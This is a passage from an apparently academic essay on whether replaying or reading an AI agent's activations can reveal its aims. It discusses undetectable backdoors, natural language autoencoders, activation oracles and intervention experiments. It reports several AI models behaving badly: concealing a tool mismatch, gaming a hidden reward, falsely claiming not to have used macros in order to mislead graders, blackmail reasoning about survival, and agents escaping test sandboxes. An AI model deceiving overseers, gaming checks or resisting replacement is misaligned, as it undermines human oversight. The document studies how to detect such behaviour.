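On a strict reading of the definition, the hidden state of a long run is essentially opaque to humans. An inspector who read one number per second, without sleeping, would need 519 years to read the cache of a 100,000-token run. But the definition covers only the relevant elements, and Humphreys allows that relevance varies. One mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another considers too trivial to write down. If the agent's reason for deleting the test depended on a few hundred numbers, an inspector could in principle know all of those and ignore the rest. However, picking them out would take much of the understanding that the inspector lacks.

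Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Even with complete knowledge of the molecules, Weinberg wrote, "all you would have would be a mountain of computer tape." How would anyone recognise temperature or turbulence in it? Physicists can calculate temperature from the tape because they already have the concept and a theory that connects it to the average energy of the molecules' random motion. We have the concept of wanting a clean report, but no theory that connects it to a language model's keys and values. That concept also comes from human psychology and may fit a language model badly.

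This suggests that the opacity of hidden state could diminish. Humphreys himself says that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate, the opacity in applying those equations would disappear. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity in general comes in degrees. An inspector who knows only that one layer of a model mostly tracks file names is slightly better off than one who knows nothing about the model.

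### What kind of transparency replay provides

The philosopher Kathleen Creel thinks the standard accounts treat several different things as one. Humphreys suggested in an earlier book that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel objects that checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime, and that someone who finished might still not understand how the steps combine to produce the result. She distinguishes three forms of transparency and argues that a person can have any one of them without the others.

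Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Climate scientists can lose it even with handwritten programs, because over the years they add local fixes that work but have no theoretical basis. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists had two standard software packages that implemented the same model, and they discovered coding errors only when they compared the results. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Astronomers need it when they send telescopes up on balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data. Studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this corruption.

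Replay provides run transparency because it gives the inspector the values that the model computed from this log with these weights. It could even help detect a fault like the astronomers' flipped bits. If a memory error at call 120 had changed the agent's output, a replay on a sound machine would probably produce a different output, which would alert the inspector.

Replay adds little to structural transparency. The developers already know which matrices each layer applies, and Creel points out that a map of a system's components explains little when they are as tiny, simple and numerous as a network's neurons. She also describes a case very close to replay, in which an observer with the input and the weights could trace the responses of thousands of neurons through the layers of an image classifier and predict its final answer. Creel concludes that this observer lacks functional transparency,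 because they still would not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

Our inspector needs that form. An agent's aim is a fact about the rule that connects situations to choices, and one set of recomputed values is a single application of that rule.

Creel's discussion of LIME shows that people can learn something about the rule without looking inside the system. LIME takes one decision by a classifier, tests how the output changes for similar inputs, and fits a simple model to the results. A doctor who asks why a diagnostic program concluded that a patient has flu might learn that the main factors were sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue. The program itself weighed hundreds or thousands of small factors rather than using this list, and LIME's account is accurate only for similar patients. Similarly, a branch test on the coding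 agent can show that it deletes the test more often when a deadline is near, but not what numbers it computes between input and output.

Another problem would remain even if someone learned to interpret those numbers. In one of Creel's examples, Google researchers generated images of the features an image classifier used to identify dumbbells, and the dumbbells came with arms attached. The researchers took this for a training mistake, probably caused by photographs that always showed someone lifting the weight. Creel uses the case to argue that the factors behind a machine's classifications often differ in kind from the reasons people would give. The coding agent might likewise have a single internal feature that responds to old code, failing tests and approaching deadlines together. An inspector could then read that feature accurately and still not know whether the agent was honest or merely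 after a clean report.

### A proven limit on inspection

The case for opacity so far rests on what people currently cannot do. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models, no inspector with realistic computing power can detect a planted backdoor, even with full access to the weights, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

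They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could give the classifier a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it slightly. The bank's accuracy tests would not catch this, because such changes almost never occur by chance. The bank might therefore examine the model itself.

Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training, $\tilde{h}$ one with a backdoor, and $D$ a detection program that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The program receives a complete description of the classifier, including every weight, as well as the training data. The backdoor is undetectable in this setting if, for every $D$ that runs in polynomial time,

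$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon(n).$$

A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size, $n$. The gap $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$, so for large $n$ the program does almost no better than guessing.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two classes of model. The first is classifiers trained with random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through randomly chosen wave functions and then trains a simple classifier on the results. The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which in turn rests on the worst-case difficulty of problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The second is networks with one hidden layer of random units, and that proof assumes that it is hard to find a small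 planted pattern in random data. If someone found a fast method for either problem, the corresponding guarantee would no longer hold. The paper also has a result for any model, but it covers only inspectors who can query the model but cannot see its weights.

The theorem implies that regenerating activations does not make backdoors in these models detectable. If a detector could succeed using the weights and regenerated activations, it could be combined with the step that computes the activations, which is fast, into a single fast program that needs only the weights and the data. The theorem rules out such a program. An inspector can therefore replay the classifier on as many ordinary inputs as time allows and still be unable to tell whether it has a backdoor. This limit is relevant to aims because a backdoor concerns how the model would behave on inputs that no log contains.

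Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not require detecting a backdoor. The bank could supply the randomness used in training and demand proof that the company used it. It could also add random noise to every application, which can disable a backdoor that depends on small changes. However, the bank needs to know roughly how small those changes are, and a company that knows about the noise can design a backdoor that works despite it.

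### Do real models resemble the worst case?

There are good reasons to doubt that this theorem describes an ordinary coding agent. The models in the proofs have little in common with an 80-layer language model. The proofs also assume a dishonest trainer who deliberately hides a secret, while most developers don't want to hide their model's aims from themselves. The theorem rules out a fast inspection method that works on every model, but the typical model could still be easy, or at least possible, to inspect. Factoring is similar. Half of all whole numbers are even, so it is easy to find a factor of them, and RSA is secure only because people deliberately choose numbers that are hard to factor.

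*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some support to the optimists. Kaneko studied backdoors that an attacker installs by adding misleading examples to the training data. The secret condition influences training only through the labels on those examples, so a training process that installs the condition has in effect learned it from them. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The two papers are compatible because the dishonest company in the earlier proofs tampers with the randomness of training, not the data.

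If an agent came to prefer clean reports because its training rewarded them, that preference was also learned, and there is no obvious reason for it to be cryptographically protected. But this is an extrapolation, and our inspector has less to work with than Kaneko's defender, who has many examples labelled by whether they set off the backdoor. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not supply these examples. Our inspector has only one deleted test and does not know how to label it.

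Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, makes a more practical objection. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A physicist later cited the incident as proof that monitoring does not work. Henry replies that the main model looked unreadable because nobody had read it. He says that, as far as the published reports show, nobody examined its internals during the incident, and the investigators could not even query it afterwards.

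This is a fair answer to anyone who concludes from the incident that hidden state can't be understood. But Henry also accepts that the model went unread partly because the tools for such a complicated episode are still immature. Even if better tools could eventually read the state, that doesn't help an investigator who has to report next month.

### Reasons that people can examine

Suppose the test that the coding agent deleted would have caught a fault in the billing software. The company releases the software, it charges several thousand customers twice, and they want to know who is to blame. Legal writers have begun to worry about cases like this. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable by making it less scrutable. They open with the Hugging Face break-in and other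 incidents from the same year, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a police department.

Accountability might require knowing the agent's reasons. If the agent relied on an old design document that said the feature no longer existed, much of the blame falls on whoever left the document in the project. If training had taught the agent to seek clean reports, the model's developer bears more of the blame, and other companies that use the same model have cause for concern. The customers would want to test whichever explanation they were given, so they would need it in a form they could dispute.

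Suppose the developer replays the run and hands over the log, the weights and 33 gigabytes of regenerated state. The customers' expert repeats the calculation and gets the same result, which gives some assurance that the log is genuine. But the customers cannot dispute 33 gigabytes of numbers, any more than they could dispute a tape of molecular positions. Creel mentions that European data protection law lets people ask for an explanation of certain automated decisions about them. Someone who asked why a bank had refused them a loan and received a file of activations would reasonably feel that the bank had not answered.

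Sometimes the log alone is enough. Creel discusses the scores that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Some rely on the number of previous arrests, and if the police arrest people of one race more often for the same conduct, the scores reproduce that bias. A defendant can challenge such a score by showing what data went into it and how the data were collected, without knowing anything about the calculation. Similarly, if the old design document is in the coding agent's log, the customers can point to it without looking at any hidden state.

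Some forms of accountability don't depend on the agent's reasons. The customers could hold the company responsible simply for letting an agent delete tests without asking anyone, and a court could order refunds on that basis. Motive matters more when the company decides what to change. Correcting the document would solve the problem if the agent had been misinformed, but if it had wanted a clean report, it might well delete another test the following week.

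Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, warn that people sometimes assume that if they can see a computational system, they know how it works and can govern it. Replay makes this mistake easy because it reveals the agent's state completely and exactly. Replay may also be unavailable when someone needs it. According to LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, state laws in the United States require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep. A developer could report the billing fault promptly and then delete the log, leaving nothing to replay. Even with the log intact, someone would still have to work out from the regenerated numbers why the agent deleted the test, and the customers would need a way to check that explanation without relying on the developer's word.

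## The view that trained tools can read hidden state

Optimists about hidden state think that the activations contain the information inspectors want, and that inspectors need a tool to read it. On this view, inspectors are in the position of the enemy clerk, who could not compare two digits but learned the order as soon as a colleague compared them for him.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, English essays by native speakers of nine other languages and asked it to name each writer's native language. They also asked it for the ages of bloggers and the periods of old books. Then they withheld the text and gave the model only an activation reader's descriptions of four to eight of the activations it computes when it reads that text. They tried 32 wordings of the question, and with almost every one the model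 was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

The descriptions added no Shannon information beyond what the text and the weights already contained, but they let the model use more of it. The model had apparently computed information about the writers that it could not put into an answer. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so it had less to gain from the descriptions.

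On this view, replay matters because it gives the tools their input, the vector at a particular layer and position. The tools are new. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as writing in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", and most of the results below come from the following year.

### From an activation to words and back

Engineers can train a program to translate French using texts that people have already translated, but no such collection exists for activations, because nobody knows the correct description of one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate an activation into words and then translate the words back into an activation. They can compare the result with the original activation without needing a correct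 description.

The first translator, the activation verbaliser, starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the program replaces the usual token embedding with the activation, rescaled to a suitable size. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all.

The second translator, the activation reconstructor, is a copy of the same model cut off after the layer the activation came from. Its only input is the description. A final matrix calculation turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original vector.

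Let $h$ be the original activation, $z$ the description and $AR(z)$ the reconstructor's guess. The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

To make the number easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, $\bar h$. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

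$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2\big]}.$$

Suppose an agent has only two possible activations, which are equally common. It computes $(1, 0)$ when it judges a test obsolete and $(0, 1)$ when it wants a clean report. The average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor outputs $(0.96, 0.28)$ for the first and $(0.28, 0.96)$ for the second, its squared error is 0.08 in both cases, and the fraction of variance explained is $1 - 0.08/0.5 = 0.84$.

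Two untrained copies would do this badly. The verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding, so at first it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, what a language model would need to be "thinking about" at each point. The verbaliser learns to produce these answers from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the answers. This usually brings the fraction explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

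Reinforcement learning does the rest. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and each earns a reward of

$$r = -\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2.$$

Training then makes the better descriptions more likely. For the open models, the researchers used GRPO, the method that Jung had trouble applying to Coconut. It works here because the verbaliser draws its words at random, so its descriptions of the same activation differ. Meanwhile, the reconstructor is trained to recover the original activations from the new descriptions. A penalty also discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. After training, the autoencoders explained between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance.

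### Why the loss does not reward truth

The loss compares the original vector with its reconstruction and doesn't check whether the text between them is accurate. In the two-activation example, the verbaliser might correctly write "the test is out of date" for $(1, 0)$ and "get rid of the failure" for $(0, 1)$. Swapping the two sentences and retraining the reconstructor to match would leave every reconstruction exactly as good as before, but an inspector who believed the sentences would get the agent's motive wrong every time.

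Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this. If the descriptions are consistently relabelled and the reconstructor undoes the relabelling, every reconstruction score stays the same, so a score can't be used to certify that a description means what it appears to mean. Real autoencoders are unlikely to swap whole sentences, since both halves begin with a model's ordinary command of English. But Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an autoencoder was taught implausible claims during its warm start. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one, though judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

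Useless text could also get a good score in two other ways. The translators could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could copy out the prompt, much as SipIt recovers it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code by shuffling the passages, rewording them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. The verbaliser can't copy the whole prompt because the activations come from contexts longer than the description is allowed to be, but some descriptions do quote parts of it.

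The warm start is harder to dismiss as a source of error. It trains the verbaliser to imitate another model's guesses about what a language model might be thinking, and a guess can sound right even when the activation being read doesn't support it. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Readings that other evidence confirmed

The case for the tool therefore rests on what people have found with it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the answer began, often before anything in the prompt could have suggested it, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired questions translated into English with answers left in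 the original language. They could check this without relying on the autoencoder, and when they searched the training data they found such examples.

Another case resembles the deleted test. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the disagreement. It might have been concealing the tool's result, or it might have relied on its own arithmetic. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, also showed that the model's earlier answer had more influence than the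 tool's.

The inspector of the coding agent lacks this kind of evidence. If the descriptions from call 100 onwards were repeatedly about the release date and making the failures go away, while the log covered only old features, the inspector would have a reason to look further.

### Putting questions to an activation

A verbaliser decides for itself what to mention. An inspector with a particular question may prefer an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt that gives the number of a layer, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a review is positive. They then add one activation from the model under study at each placeholder. If $v$ is that activation and $h$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder after an early layer, the oracle continues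 with

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The fraction scales $v$ to length 1, and multiplying by $\lVert h\rVert$ makes it as long as the oracle's own vector, so inputs from different layers have comparable lengths. The oracle then writes its answer in ordinary text.

Training uses questions whose answers the researchers already know. Some are about a hidden instruction, such as the tone an assistant was told to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In a third exercise, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the activations, so researchers can make training examples from any text. About a million examples were enough, and training took 10 processor-hours for an 8-billion-weight model. For comparison, the reinforcement learning for a natural language autoencoder on a 27-billion-weight model took 576 processor-hours (16 processors for a day and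 a half).

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. Other models followed a coded instruction that they would not reveal, and on these the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. The oracles had not been trained on activations from such models, so they had learned something fairly general. On one of the three kinds of secret, however, they did worse than starting a sentence with words like "The secret is" and letting the model finish it, which requires no activations.

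The wording of a question can also bias an oracle's answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles, small changes of wording shifted the scores by about 10%. Asking whether the agent wanted a clean report puts that idea into the prompt, which may make the oracle more likely to agree. A verbaliser provides better evidence if its output mentions a clean report without a question to prompt it.

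The Jacobian lens is much simpler than either tool. A Jacobian is a table showing how a small change in each input of a calculation affects each output. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one fixed matrix for each layer, then uses that matrix to turn an activation into a list of words for the concepts the model represents there. A list of words leaves less room for a made-up story than full sentences do. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, this version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

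### Suspicions that a model does not write down

An agent with some other aim may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Developers look for signs of this recognition in a model's written reasoning, but a model could suspect a test without writing that down. Henry points out that testing fails if a model behaves differently when watched, but reading what the model computes may still work.

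Anthropic tried this before it released Claude Opus 4.6. One of its tests gives a model evidence that an engineer named Kyle intends to replace it and is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion, but the descriptions of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

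To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each transcript, produced descriptions for them and had a language model check whether any referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model on 97%. They ran the procedure on 16 sets of test problems. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of those sets, and in seven of the ten the model had never written that it suspected a test. Anthropic gives some of the figures:

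| Setting | Transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding problems | 26% |
| Ordinary conversations with users | under 1% |

The comparison with ordinary use is essential, because one flagged token out of 50 is enough to count. Suppose that a reader falsely mentions a test in one description out of a thousand. If the errors are independent, it will still flag

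$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of transcripts. Among transcripts of real programming work, the procedure flagged 2 out of 50, and both turned out to be conversations about designing tests.

The researchers could not check directly what the model believed, so they changed things that should affect the belief. They rewrote the problems in eleven tests to look more like real requests, and the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some differences were small enough to be chance. They also pushed the model's internal state towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the rate moved in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the readings follow the model's suspicion, but it does not show that 16% is accurate. On the blackmail test, the procedure flagged fewer transcripts than the written reasoning did, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell near the passage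 where the model stated its suspicion.

Suspecting a test is a belief, and models with quite different aims could hold it. Opus 4.6 might have left Kyle alone in a real company too, or it might have done so only because it suspected a test. From the reading, the developer learns that the test was a weaker guide to the model's aims than it looked, but not what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

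A different experiment comes closer to revealing an aim. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included in its instructions a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. Without that line, the model always gave an odd number, which is a simpler reason to think the reward was responsible. This comparison is a branch test, and it would have shown what the model was after even if nobody had read its activations. The effect was fragile and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

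Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, produced an example during training that nobody had set up. It was told to do a task without macros, which are small stored programs, but it used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The descriptions characterized the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. If the descriptions are right, they reveal an aim, or at least the purpose of one action, that did not appear in the model's own words. Bazzani and Mossing report that Anthropic's researchers have since found unspoken reasoning about graders in Claude Opus 4.8 as well.

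### Searching for a planted motive

The best test of whether a tool can find a model's aim uses a model whose aim is already known. For this purpose, researchers built the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that adds chocolate to recipes. They first trained it on text about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 odd preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The chocolate, the requests for tips and dozens of other habits all served one aim, which was to please reward models.

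Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, look for this motive by talking to the model and using various tools. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools for studying the model's internals. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and found descriptions that connected the chocolate with known biases of reward models.

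This is the optimists' strongest result. The auditor had to find one explanation for many separate habits, and it could do so from activations without finding the data that had caused the habits. This matters because people inspecting ordinary models may have no such data to find.

Still, more than five audits in six failed. A company could repeat the audit, and if each attempt had an independent 13% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. The company would then need some way to pick the right report out of ten, most of them wrong. The auditor also had help that a real inspector might lack, because the researchers read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model biases. Autoencoders trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model, the depth used in most of the other experiments,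 revealed individual habits but not the motive behind them.

A report won if it established that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, which is slightly less than establishing that the model aimed to exploit them. The trainers had made sure that this model both knew about the biases and wanted to exploit them, but an ordinary model might know that reward models score flattery highly and make no use of the fact. To tell the two kinds of model apart, the auditor needed to see the chocolate in the model's recipes as well as the words in the feature descriptions. The autoencoder mainly helped the auditor connect habits it had already seen, and helped little in finding more.

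Another approach looks for what training has added. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a model and a retrained copy on the same prompt, subtracted one activation from the other and gave the difference to a verbaliser. For most of the copies that hid a secret word, the description named it. The most useful positions were in the fixed text that precedes every user request. This fits the idea that an aim that depends on the weights is present in every new run, before the agent has a task. However, a secret word is easier to name than an aim. On models trained to give harmful advice, the method did better than questioning the model from outside but worse than the best existing techniques for comparing models.

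### False details and blind spots

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of activations often made false claims about the text, and that training did not make these claims less common. One description of Opus 4.6's activations as it worked on its rabbit couplet quoted a line about painting in a white jacket, which was not in the prompt. For a passage on Korean historical records, a description might correctly give the subject but name a source that the passage never mentioned. Themes were more reliable than details, and claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers advise reading for themes and then confirming the findings by another method.

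An inspector can catch an invented quotation in a description by checking the log, but can't catch an invented motive that way. False details may come from the verbaliser filling gaps with likely text, and it may be less prone to do so with motives, but nobody has shown this.

Bazzani and Mossing substantially improved the accuracy of the descriptions by adding a short final stage of training, which used a language model to reward claims that the text supported and penalise those it contradicted. When they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and evasive. The method also covers only claims checkable against the text, so it gives no direct reward for correctly explaining why a model did something.

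Readers can miss things, too. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to hide a secret word and then trained a separate oracle on each model's activations. One might expect an oracle to know its own model best. The results for the models that gave hints, with no other material mixed into their training, were the reverse:

| Oracle's training | Named the exact word |
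|---|---|
| On the original model, with no secret | 94% |
| On a model hiding a different word | 71% |
| On a model hiding the same word | 35% |

Probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to output it, so the oracle had received the information but lost it before answering. This was probably because the word was in the background of every training example and was hardly ever the answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, an oracle could miss a lasting aim for the same reason, since the aim would be in the background of every run. The effect was smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret. Not every tool has this weakness, since the autoencoder in the Haiku audit started as a copy of the model under investigation and its output still mentioned that model's motive. But a tool's failure to mention a motive is poor evidence that the motive is absent.

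Verbalisers also leave gaps in long runs because they take so much computation. A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position of a 100,000-token run at one layer would take some 50 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. This helped with facts that a model had made up, which leave a trace over a whole passage, until the window became longer than the passage. Wider windows always gave worse results for secret words, which show up mostly at the start of an answer. A decision to delete a test might leave either kind of trace, so it is unclear whether averaging would help to detect it.

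### Telling a true account from a near miss

The inspector of the coding agent has two nearly identical accounts of the deletion. The description "software tests, deletion, release deadline" would fit both. In October 2026, Denamganaï published a study of this difficulty.

For each of about 190 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and then edited it into several false ones, changing one or two claims each time. A judge, also a language model, had to rank the accounts using only an autoencoder's description of an activation. Because false accounts sometimes give themselves away by their style, the study also measured how well the judge did with descriptions of the wrong conversations. The gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right description closes. In a made-up case where the judge scores 40% with the wrong descriptions and 47% with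 the right ones, the gain is

$$\frac{47 - 40}{100 - 40} \approx 12\%.$$

That was the actual gain for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models in the study. For Gemma-3-12B it was about 25%. When the judge read the conversation itself, the gain was between 92% and 100%. An activation oracle did little better than the Qwen autoencoder, at 19%. The descriptions captured the topic but lost the details that distinguish competing accounts, so the gain for Qwen was higher, at 58% to 74%, when the task was to identify which conversation an activation came from.

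The autoencoder blurs details that anyone can check, which gives little reason to trust it on details that nobody can check. An optimist could object, with some justification, that the two models are small and that nobody needs an autoencoder to learn what a conversation said. The judge had no trouble understanding the transcript, so these descriptions could help it less than the descriptions of essays could help Qwen3-8B.

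Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions reveal when a hint caused a model's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint in the prompt, and Denamganaï reran each question without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A simple probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could tell little about its role.

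### Topics, beliefs and aims

Whether a hint changed an answer is a smaller version of the question about the deleted test. Both questions are about what the model would have done if one thing had been different, and an aim consists of such facts. A tool trained to read hidden state can identify topics very well, and beliefs fairly well, and still be no help with these questions.

Bazzani and Mossing, writing in November 2026, found much the same with a different hint. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed, and asked a judge to predict from a description whether it would. Scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training, as they did on all their tests. After that, neither more training nor any of their improvements to the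 autoencoder made a difference, although the improvements helped with most other tasks. They also cite a study in which several tools for reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. The probe in the October study is evidence against this, at least for hints, because it detected the influence that the descriptions left out. The models and tasks differed, so both findings could be right. If activations do contain the information, better training of the tools might help them extract it; otherwise, inspectors will have to get it by rerunning the model with something changed.

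More of the same training may not make the descriptions more useful. Reconstruction kept improving over 500 rounds, but the descriptions got worse at revealing the period of an old book or the method behind a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing think training may replace details that contribute little to reconstruction with others that contribute more but are less useful to an auditor. An inspector who picked the autoencoder with the best reconstruction score could therefore choose a worse tool.

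Suppose the inspector of the coding agent reads a description at call 119 that mentions making the failure disappear. The weight this deserves depends on how often such a phrase appears under each explanation. If it appears in 30% of runs where an agent wants a clean report and 10% of runs where it honestly judges a test obsolete, then by Bayes' rule it triples the odds of the clean-report explanation. An inspector who began by giving that explanation a 25% chance (odds of one to three) would now give it 50% (even odds). If the rates were 30% and 25%, the probability would rise only to about 29%. Nobody has measured these rates for motives that arise by accident, and the October study gives reason to think they are close together.

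The description would still be useful as a lead. The inspector could use it to choose which of hundreds of possible changes to try, such as restarting the run without the deadline or with a failure that is easy to fix. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the tool this way, to suggest explanations with little effort before someone tests them by other means.

Developers have a growing need for such leads. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term project of fully understanding neural networks to safety work that could have an effect within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models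 at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. However, when Anthropic introduced its autoencoders in May 2026, it called them impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model in training, and said that its researchers try to corroborate what they find before fully trusting it.

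## The view that changing the state tells more than reading it

In the blackmail test with Kyle, some models write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" and then threaten him. An inspector reading this would probably conclude that they were trying to stay alive. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation by removing such sentences. They collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four open models, restarted each run 100 times at every sentence, and looked at the restarts in which the idea never came back. The models' choices hardly changed. The KL divergence (a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities) was about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of two to four percentage points in an even choice between two outcomes. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing Kyle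 about his affair, had more influence.

Macar and colleagues don't regard this as proof that the models had no wish to survive, since a model's internal state might not match its words. But the sentence about survival was a poor guide to why the models acted, and reading it more carefully could not have revealed that.

People who favour intervention would treat every description of an aim this way, including one from an activation reader. A description covers only what happened, but an aim also concerns what the agent would have done under other conditions. An inspector who changes something and reruns the agent observes some of that directly, without a theory that connects keys and values to human motives.

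### Three places to intervene

An inspector can change the text of the log, a vector in the hidden state, or the weights.

| Place | Precision | What follows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line of the log | Anyone can read the change, but one sentence may suggest several things to the model | The model recomputes all later state from the new text | As long as the line stays in the prompt |
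| A cached or continuous vector | Exact as arithmetic, uncertain in meaning | Later tokens draw on the changed vector | Until the server rebuilds the cache |
| The weights | Good for single facts, largely untested for aims | State can change in every run | Until someone restores the old weights |

Editing text seems the simplest way to change the state, but a model may ignore words it would not have written. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning of models that were heading toward blackmail. Sentences written by hand, or copied from other models or other runs, had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. The researchers then had the model itself write many continuations from the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. Some of these replacements cut blackmail by as much as 100%.

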